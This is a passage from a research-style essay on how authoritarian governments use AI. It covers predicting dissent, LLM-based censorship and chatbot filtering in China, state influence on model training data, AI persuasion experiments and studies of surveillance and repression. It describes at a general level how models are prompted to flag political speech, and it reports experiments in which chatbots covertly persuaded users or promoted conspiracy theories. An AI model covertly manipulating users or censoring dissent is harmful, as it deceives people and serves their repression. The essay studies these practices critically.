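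OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" Uyghur-related people travelled. OpenAI banned the account and could not establish whether anyone had built the tool.

### The calibration dilemma

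The threshold for a risk score involves the same trade-off as in face recognition, but here a low threshold flags innocent people, who may then turn against the government, and a high one misses opponents, who are then free to organize. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

Suppose a country has 100 million people, of whom 10,000 are organizers who could start a protest movement. The police can run the same model at a low threshold or a high one:

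| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of organizers detected | 90% | 50% |
| Share of other people wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Organizers flagged | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Organizers missed | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Other people flagged | about 1 million | about 10,000 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an organizer | 0.9% | 33% |

A false positive rate of 1% sounds good, but at the low threshold more than 99% of the people flagged are harmless. The reason is that organizers are so rare. If $b$ is the share of the population who are organizers (the base rate), $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged person really is an organizer is

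$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is only one in 10,000, so even a small $f$ swamps the numerator.

Whether this matters to the ruler depends on what the wrongly flagged people do next. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos argued that people may become threats because the system has labelled them as threats. If 1% of the million people wrongly flagged at the low threshold became organizers, there would be about 10,000 new ones, more than the 9,000 the system caught. At the high threshold, the same rate would create only 100. The 1% is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real rate.

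Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening at politically sensitive moments and loosening abruptly after a backlash. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy. Local officials had enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country, and people held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using any forbidden words. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues add in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026) that the movement had been growing for months despite heavy censorship, and that by the end people were criticizing the central leadership directly. On 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the restrictions.

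The episode shows that a government with excellent surveillance can provoke a backlash and give way. It is weaker evidence about predicting dissent. The lockdowns were meant to stop a virus and confined loyal citizens and dissidents alike, so a more accurate model of who was disloyal would not have prevented the anger. The economy was also under strain, which gave the government another reason to retreat. Relaxing health rules, as the government did on 7 December, is also different from raising the threshold at which the police treat someone as a dissident.

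Anastasopoulos's other example is closer to political repression. In Henan province, the covid system labelled people who wanted to protest about a banking scandal as infected, which restricted their movements. Public outrage forced the government to scale back. But this example has a different weakness, because the labels were deliberately false. No threshold would have prevented them, since the system had not misidentified the protesters.

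### Whether the dilemma is permanent

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the dilemma is structural and will not disappear with more data or better engineering. They are right that someone has to set a threshold for any imperfect model, but a better model can reduce both errors at once. One that found 90% of the organizers and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of everyone else would flag 9,000 organizers and about 10,000 other people. The ruler's choice of threshold would then matter much less.

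The platform's errors in 2017 are a poor guide to how accurate such models can become, because it largely matched people against crude rules about petrol and phone numbers. A language model that reads messages can look for evidence of a plan, which is a far better sign of an organizer than having a passport. Such a model would surely be more accurate than the 100-point form, but it is much less clear that it would get as low as one false positive in 10,000.

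Predicting dissent is hard partly because the police rarely learn when they were wrong. If they detain someone who would never have protested, that person has no chance to prove it. Qabylqai's interrogators handed her a confession and shouted at her to sign it. A developer who treated such confessions as confirmed cases would train the next model to repeat the mistake. Prediction is also hard because protest depends on what other people do. In Kuran's example, a person who will join only after two others may not know beforehand whether they will protest. Even if the police knew everyone's opinions perfectly, they still couldn't be sure whether a crowd would form. They could, however, do much to prevent protests by finding the few people who would go first.

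Repression also leaves AI with less data to learn from, because people who fear punishment stop expressing their views. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Using an experiment and Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI became less accurate at censoring as repression increased, especially during political crises, and that more data did not easily fix this. The experiment tested how well AI classifies messages, not how well it predicts what people will do, but prediction should also be harder when people hide their views.

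Yang goes further in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* and says that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are all insufficient. That is probably too strong. More data from the same frightened population may not help much, but Yang also finds that data from free countries improves the censor's accuracy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that authoritarian governments could also train on posts from X or Facebook, where people write more openly.

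The ruler may also not mind the false positives. Moving from the high threshold to the low one in the table catches 4,000 more organizers and about 990,000 more harmless people, or roughly 250 harmless people for each extra organizer. A government that valued its citizens' freedom would find that appalling. But according to Abliz, officials in Xinjiang thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to let one criminal escape, and by that standard the low threshold is preferable.

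A ruler's indifference does not prevent a backlash, but choosing victims from a small minority might. According to estimates that Human Rights Watch considered credible, the Chinese authorities held up to a million of Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in camps. That is up to one in 13 of those groups, but less than 0.1% of China's 1.4 billion people. The zero-covid lockdowns, by contrast, affected the majority in the country's biggest cities. This may be why they set off a national protest movement and mass detention in Xinjiang did not, though censorship and the number of police in Xinjiang must also have played a part.

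Fear can suppress much dissent even when the predictions are bad. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the exaggerated belief in an all-seeing state the "panopticon bluff", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They argue in *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, the University of Georgia's summary of their article, that fear fades once people recognize the limits of surveillance. In Xinjiang, though, people were afraid partly because they could not work out the rules. One man told Human Rights Watch that nobody knew which apps or files counted as unlawful, and many others avoided saying anything of substance even to relatives. Learning that the platform was inaccurate would not have reassured them, because the threat of being sent to a camp was real. But random punishment also gives people less reason to obey, since, as Anastasopoulos points out, authoritarian rule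 relies on the belief that those who comply will be left alone.

People can also adapt by wearing masks, writing in code or moving from public posts to private chats. Protesters who held up blank sheets of paper were adapting in this way. The authorities in Xinjiang dealt with evasion by treating it as suspicious in itself, and the Aksu list includes people detained for repeatedly switching off their phones. This makes hiding dangerous, but it also creates more false positives, since a phone may keep switching off because of a bad battery.

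Officials may be the hardest problem for the ruler to solve with better engineering. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Beijing judges local officials by how stable their areas look, which gives them a reason to play down signs of trouble, and the false reports then become data for the next system. In Xinjiang, officials both overreported and underreported threats. One official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that once there were quotas for arrests, officials began picking people up at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accusing them of extremism. Later, when there were more alerts than they could check properly, they rarely marked anyone as suspicious. They would often ask a villager only whether he had been working in the fields for the past few days, and if he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

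The app already scored officials on their work and logged their location when they filed a report. These records could show that an official had gone to the house, but not that the official had asked honest questions. Lian discusses the same weakness in a later Journal of Democracy article, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), arguing that a regime still relies on people who can shirk or disobey, however much it can monitor with machines.

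## Controlling what people read, say and believe

However well a government predicts dissent, it will miss some opponents. They are much less dangerous if they cannot find out how many other people agree with them, so authoritarian governments also control what people publish and read. Language models make this cheaper. Chatbots are also something new for governments to control, because many people now ask them things they would once have looked up in a newspaper or a search engine.

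### Automated censorship

The simplest censorship software blocks any message that contains a word from a list. WeChat, China's main messaging app, also blocks some combinations of words that are harmless separately, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). These lists miss euphemisms such as "May 35th", which people have used online to mean 4 June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Human readers have had to catch what the lists miss, and China's "public opinion monitoring" industry employs tens of thousands of people, according to Global Voices (2025).

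To automate this work, a developer gives a language model instructions that describe the forbidden topics, adds the post, and asks for a category and a priority. Suppose someone comments on a report of an old politician's illness with "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", a Chinese proverb about followers who desert a fallen patron. A list of banned words would miss the comment unless it included ordinary words like "tree" or "monkeys". But a language model has a good chance of classifying the comment as political satire, because its training data will have included many uses of the proverb and it can process the comment together with the report. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, the censors can ban a new topic in minutes, without first collecting examples of it.

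TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, published in March 2025, described a leaked database of 133,000 examples for a model that flags sensitive content. The examples include content that does not call for protest, such as a complaint about rural poverty, a news report about a corrupt party member, and a plea for help about police extorting entrepreneurs. Global Voices adds that the data came with prompts for classifying and ranking content, in a scheme with 38 categories. *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) lists political satire, Taiwanese politics and labour disputes among the targets. The leak is good evidence of what the developers wanted to catch, but not of how accurate the model was or how widely it was used.

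China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has also given some confirmation that companies are moving beyond word lists. It reported that during an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, the technology company 360 and another firm improved their "semantic recognition" models to block politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately (quoted in Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

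China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in summer 2026, forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and on paper it also applies to people outside China. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. Their claim is plausible for online posts, but much less so for what parents say at home.

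The speed of censorship may matter as much as its accuracy. A call to meet in the square on Saturday can reach thousands of people if it stays up for six hours, but hardly anyone if it is removed within a minute. Barez, Friend and colleagues report in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that Russian state-sponsored groups use automated monitoring to find and suppress opposition content, often within minutes. The works they cite for this are from 2015 and 2019, so governments could act this quickly before they had good language models.

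### Rules for recommendation systems and chatbots

China regulates online posts and also the algorithms that choose what people see. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that since March 2022, major platforms whose recommendation systems can affect public opinion have had to file key details and a self-assessment in a national registry, and update the filing when the system changes. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the first filings, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, in August 2022.

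The government extended this approach to chatbots in 2023 with its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits anything that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Providers must use lawful training data, and must screen outputs and retrain the model to prevent illegal content. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before release. The CAC reported that 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

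The companies censor their own models, and the CAC checks their work, in part by asking the models sensitive questions. The CAC can fine or close a company that allows too much, and in July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two services to shut down for not meeting legal requirements. A company that blocks too much risks only annoying its users, so most companies have good reason to be overcautious.

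A developer can apply the rules at several points. It can leave forbidden material out of the training data, as the Chinese company BaiChuan did when it dropped "questionable" sources during the 2025 campaign. It can train the finished model to refuse certain questions or to give the official answer. Or it can leave the model unchanged and put a filter around it.

To study the filters, Ablove and colleagues put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They asked each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated every test five times. They decrypted the traffic between the chatbots and their own browser so they could see text not shown on screen. Some questions never reached the model. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" at this stage. Other blocks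 came after a web search or while the chatbot was answering. When asked who leads China, Qwen's service sent the browser a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a warning about inappropriate content.

Filters on questions were very consistent, but filters on answers were not. Of 349 queries whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 were blocked every time, probably because a model words its answer differently on each attempt. Blocking also varied widely between companies, though all of them operate under the same rules. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, DeepSeek blocked 88, and ByteDance's Doubao blocked 14.

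Such filters were still in use in late 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes asking nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China. Twice, text appeared on the screen and then vanished.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. Some answers were worse than a refusal, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

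The gap could have other causes, such as different training data or weaker technology. But it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were just worse. Asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than where the model came from. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu say none of this proves the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's university origins might also explain its openness. Still, regulation is the obvious explanation. Most of these models are from 2023, so the exact percentages are out of date.

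Counting refusals also misses propaganda in the answers that models do give. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) had people review answers in Chinese to questions that are sensitive for the Communist Party, with 32 answers from each of four models. It classed 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of DeepSeek's as propaganda. GLM, which is also Chinese, tended to answer factually, while Microsoft's Phi evaded 59% of the questions. The sample was small, but a larger test found something similar. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics, and that they gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. Readers know that something is missing when a model refuses to answer, but they get no such warning when a fluent answer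 includes the official view.

The company that runs a model can affect its answers as much as the company that made it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions sensitive in China. Answers from DeepSeek's own service differed significantly from the other models' answers, but those from a copy of DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions sensitive in the United States, neither version stood out. This suggests that much of the difference came from DeepSeek's service and not from the model. A foreign company can run the model without a filter, but most people in China have to use the version that a domestic provider offers.

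The state's influence also reaches foreign models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports that a large public training set contained 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched state-coordinated media. These were only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but the share rose as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. When the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on just 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

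Researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in two languages. Reviewers who did not know which answer was which rated the one originally in Chinese as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Nobody has shown that Beijing planned this. A government that controls its newspapers spreads its own views across the internet, and AI companies then collect them as training data.

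American companies' caution can have a similar effect. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests in which Meta's Oversight Board used a computer in Australia to ask ten models for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump but none of the five against Xi Jinping. Two models refused no requests, so this caution is evidently the companies' choice.

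### Persuasion

Hiding information works best on people who have not made up their minds. A ruler has to persuade the others, and AI has become very good at persuasion in experiments.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first released June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI models and people persuade others in 18,978 text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

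The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. A government could hire a few champion debaters, but not one for every citizen.

AI doesn't need true arguments to persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. Neither safeguard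 would do much to protect people from a government that writes the model's instructions and censors corrections.

Researchers arranged all of these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it, then divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

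The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. When the chatbot did raise it, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more than twice as many of these covert conversations were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased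 and were less willing to keep using it.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. That should lower estimates of how much a chatbot company could secretly influence an election. But an authoritarian government doesn't need to act secretly. It can ban the rival chatbots that dissatisfied users would switch to, as China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, and it can require pupils or civil servants to have the long, open conversation that worked so well in the experiment.

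This is unlikely to shift opinion by 21 points, however. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they measured the effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. Their participants also had little reason to lie about changing their minds, whereas a civil servant who has discussed the leader's achievements with a state chatbot will probably report being convinced, whether or not it is true.

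### The ruler's information problem

That civil servant is engaging in preference falsification, and the answer goes into the government's data. In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could deepen a ruler's delusions in this way. Elections, protests and a free press are a nuisance to governments, but they reveal when a policy is failing. A ruler who suppresses them may hope to learn the same things by using AI to analyze data. But repression has already distorted the data, so the system is likely to confirm what the ruler already believed, and the resulting policies will be further from what people want.

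Suppose 60% of a population privately oppose the government. Half of these opponents say nothing, 10% criticize it openly, and the other 40% pretend to support it. Everyone else supports it sincerely and says so. Out of 1,000 people, 640 then express support and 60 express opposition, so a model that reads every post will report 91% approval, when the truth is 40%. More generally, if $q$ is the share who oppose the government, and $h$ and $s$ are the shares of those opponents who speak honestly and who stay silent, measured approval is

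$$A = \frac{1 - q(h+s)}{1 - qs}$$

A government that finds 91% of posts supportive can't tell whether 91% of people support it or some are afraid to criticize it, and reading ten times as many posts does not help. It would need to know how honest people are being, and it can't find that out by asking them.

Measured approval can also rise when real support falls. Suppose a crackdown raises real opposition to 70% but cuts the share of opponents who speak honestly from 10% to 5%. If half of opponents still stay silent and the rest claim to support the government, measured approval rises to 95% of those who answer. The same concealment of opposition causes Yang's "authoritarian data problem".

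Censorship adds to the problem when it affects AI training data. Pan and Xu note that after decades of censorship, Chinese online text contains little about protests and other collective action. When Waight's group trained Llama 2 on 64,000 state-scripted examples, the model went from describing China as an autocracy to describing it as a democracy. An official who relied on a model like that for advice would mostly get the government's own propaganda.

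The best reply is that a modern state does not have to rely on what people say in public. Frantz and colleagues accept that repression has always left dictators poorly informed, but argue that digital tools ease the problem by helping them notice discontent early. Censors still have copies of the posts they delete. Frantz and colleagues also cite research showing that China's government often leaves complaints about local corruption online because they help it monitor local officials. As for training data, the 2023 rules are aimed at services for the public, and the government could train a model for its own use on everything the censors have removed.

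People also reveal their opinions by what they do. Someone who praises the economy in public but moves their savings abroad probably has less confidence in it than they claim. Private messages and searches are less guarded than public posts, and many people also speak more freely to chatbots. Chinese chatbots commonly require a phone number, which in mainland China is tied to the owner's identity card, so the company that runs the service can often tell who asked what.

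This is a strong reply to the claim that AI must leave rulers more deluded, but it doesn't remove the problem. Behaviour is hard to interpret, since people also move money abroad to pay for a child's education. People who learn that the state is watching their searches or bank accounts become careful there too. And, as in Kuran's example, what people do alone is a poor guide to what they would do once a crowd had formed.

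AI will probably help a ruler learn about particular grievances, such as unpaid wages at one factory, much more than it helps the ruler learn how many people would defend the government in a crisis. Even knowledge of grievances will reach the ruler only if officials pass it on, and they have their own reasons to play down bad news. Before the 1989 rally in Bucharest, intercepted messages might well have shown how angry people were about Timișoara, but somebody would have had to be willing to show them to Ceaușescu.

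## Measured effects on protest and regime survival

A ruler who is badly informed about public opinion may still be able to prevent protests. Several researchers have tried to measure whether digital repression reduces protest and helps regimes last. Almost all their data come from before 2021, so they cover internet censorship, police databases, street cameras and early face recognition. Language models could have a much larger effect than these tools did, or a smaller one.

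### Why Chinese police buy face recognition

Local police forces in China buy much of their own equipment, and the finance ministry keeps a database of the contracts. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used this database in *AI-tocracy* to study how the police respond to unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events in news reports. These included protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. The researchers also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 companies that make face recognition software. About 28,000 of these contracts were with the police and other public security bodies. A city police department in Heilongjiang province signed one in 2018 for a system covering at least 30 million people.

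The researchers compared prefectures, the administrative areas between a province and a county. When unrest in a prefecture rose by roughly 18 episodes, or one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varied), police bought roughly 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter, an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations. The average prefecture had only two or three episodes of unrest per quarter, so the estimate probably depends heavily on a few restive places.

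Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest. But something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A construction boom, for example, might provoke land disputes and also give the local government more money to spend.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather as what economists call an instrument. Suppose people in two similar cities plan to demonstrate on the same day, and a thunderstorm keeps one of the crowds at home. If the police in the dry city then buy more face recognition than the police in the wet one, the demonstration is the most likely reason, since one day's weather gives them little other reason to buy it. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, taking into account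 whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then estimated how purchases responded to the unrest predicted by these combinations. The effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than before.

The larger figure is uncertain. The procedure divides the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different random starting points, the median estimate was only 0.24. Weather alone did not strongly predict unrest, so the method relies on combining it with unrest elsewhere. Bad weather can also affect police budgets by damaging the local economy, though adjusting for local income and government revenue barely changed the result. Still, every version the researchers reported showed an increase, so it is fairly safe to conclude that unrest leads Chinese police to buy face recognition.

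### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

It is harder to find out whether the systems work. The police buy most where there has been most unrest, and unrest in one quarter makes unrest in the next more likely, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in places where the police already had more of the technology. Leaving out the smaller terms, their estimate was

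$$\text{rise in unrest} = (0.92 - 0.23A)\,W$$

where $W$ is how far the weather favoured unrest and $A$ is how much face recognition the police had already bought. Both are in standard deviations above the average, as is unrest. With an average amount of face recognition, a one-unit change in the weather brought about 17 more episodes of unrest in a quarter. With one standard deviation more face recognition, it brought about 13, a cut of a quarter.

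Where the police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction in unrest was more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, presumably because somebody still had to recognize the people in the pictures. AI that schools, hospitals and state banks had bought did not clearly reduce unrest either, which makes it less likely that the cause was a modern, well-run local government.

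The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, but meets it once the researchers adjust for population. The estimate also applies only to surges in unrest. In average weather, more face recognition was associated with almost no difference in the amount of unrest. The police may have bought the most face recognition where they expected trouble, which could hide a real reduction, but the data give no direct evidence of one.

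A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This suggests that the systems replaced some of the surveillance done by patrols. Beraja and colleagues think AI is one component of the state's coercive power, but they caution that their results do not mean it has so far been the main source of China's political stability.

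### What the contracts did for the companies

The title "AI-tocracy" refers to a possible cycle in which spending on repression leads to better AI, which makes repression more effective. A company that works for the police gets money and often access to large amounts of data, and it can use what it learns in other products. Beraja and colleagues studied companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture where recent unrest had been above the median. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, but this share is less certain than the total because the researchers sorted products by customer with a model that was right only about 72% of the time.

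The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, but only 1% of the companies with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021.

Governments abroad seem to buy for similar reasons. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. In the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers wrote that mature democracies did not respond to unrest this way, and that the imports were associated with elections becoming less fair and less peaceful. The association is weak evidence that the technology damaged the elections, because a government frightened by unrest has reason both to buy cameras and to rig the vote.

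*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, by Carter and Carter, found that technology transfers from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, affected digital repression differently depending on the recipient's existing political institutions. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that other researchers have substantially overstated how far China exports digital repression.

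### Protest in other dictatorships

Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. Their measure of digital repression combines experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and running state-controlled alternatives to social media. It does not cover face recognition. When a regime's score rose by one point, which is slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one anti-government protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 58%. The number of protests fell by roughly 6% to 10%.

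Because the researchers compared each regime with itself over time, lasting differences between countries cannot explain the result. Other changes within a country could explain it, as their example of Cambodia shows. After a fraudulent election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, shut internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to look for opposition online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against the protesters, and anger about the election might have faded anyway.

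Estimates could also understate the effect of digital repression, because a government that expects protests may tighten its censorship beforehand. So the direction of the effect is plausible, but its exact size is highly uncertain.

Surveillance may not always discourage protest. In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, published in the American Journal of Political Science, Nandong uses a mathematical model to argue that surveillance can create a climate of fear, because people expect a better-informed government to repress more. But in the model, surveillance can also increase dissent where citizens have access to public information, by giving them something to coordinate around. This may help explain why the measured reductions in protest are modest, although nobody has shown that it does.

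The number of protests is also a poor guide to how much danger a ruler is in. Frantz and colleagues' data include any protest of 50 or more people, and most of these never threaten a government. In Kuran's example, the same private discontent can produce a protest of two people or of everyone. Censorship and cameras could prevent many small protests and still leave the ruler exposed to a rare large one. China's police had been buying face recognition for years when protests against zero-covid spread across the country in November 2022.

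### From buying support to arresting opponents

Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who would never protest. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, assumes a ruler who cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people. The ruler can't arrest everyone, so it makes sense to spend money on things that benefit everyone, such as welfare and hospitals. The mildly dissatisfied then stay home, and the determined opponents are too few to do much without them. Once surveillance can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone else content.

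Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's police introduced in stages. The first phase linked population databases to identity card readers in places such as hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone known for taking complaints to higher authorities) booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted police in the petitioner's home area, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, and about 660 pilot counties and city districts had them by 2012.

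Some places got the system earlier than others, so Xu could compare how much the earlier and later groups changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the system. Their paths had been fairly close to parallel beforehand.

After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 4% to 12% more in the counties that had the system than in the others. This mostly excludes the cost of the system, which the central government largely paid for. After the cameras arrived, the pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners per year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Across 660 counties, that comes to about 60 more people a year. The list of prisoners, which a US government commission compiles from human rights groups' records, is certainly incomplete.

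Counties with the first-phase system spent about 31 million yuan a year less on welfare, 10 million less on agriculture and 29 million more on security than they otherwise would have. Their welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere, and education spending hardly differed. Counties with the cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have, but no clear difference in the number of welfare centres or pupils. The results fit Xu's theory quite well, and they suggest that surveillance can also hurt people who have never opposed the government, because the government no longer has to buy their support.

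The evidence on spending is limited because Xu inferred which places had finished the first phase from awards that the ministry gave to about 40 police bureaus for their work on it. Bureaus that win such awards may well be more zealous, or better at getting money, than others. The spending data also cover only two years after the first phase. The evidence on prisoners is stronger, because the cameras arrived in three waves and earlier arrests did not predict which counties got them.

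By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more political prisoners than the other counties. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. The other counties may also have installed cameras by then. Xu did not measure whether any of this reduced protest or helped the regime survive.

Frantz and colleagues found that when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, torture and political killings tended to increase as well. In Egypt, the authorities put spyware on dissidents' phones, read their messages and used what they learned to choose whom to arrest. They reportedly arrested at least 33 opposition figures because of these attacks. Knowing whom to target makes arrest and torture more useful to a ruler, as Xu's theory also implies. Frantz and colleagues found no sign that violence led to digital repression, but a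 ruler who decided to crack down might well have increased both at once.

### Whether regimes last longer

The best-known claim that digital tools keep dictators in power comes from *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 Foreign Affairs essay by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright. They wrote that digital methods rival those of the Stasi in many ways and may even improve on them. According to figures from the essay quoted by Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but for nearly 25 years since then.

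Those figures cannot show that technology was the cause. Many of today's dictatorships were already old when the internet arrived, including China's, which dates from 1949, and North Korea's, from 1948. Coups, once the main threat to dictatorships, have also become rarer. And a regime that has lasted decades probably has the money and organization to build a good censorship system, so durability could lead to digital repression.

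The same three researchers were much more cautious in their academic paper, which appeared a month later and where they describe the overall link between digital repression and regime collapse as small and statistically insignificant. Between 2001 and 2017, 41 of the regimes in their data collapsed, and the average risk of collapse was just under 4% a year. When they compared regimes with one another, an extra point of digital repression was associated with a risk about 1.3 percentage points lower, but this result was not statistically significant under other standard methods. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero.

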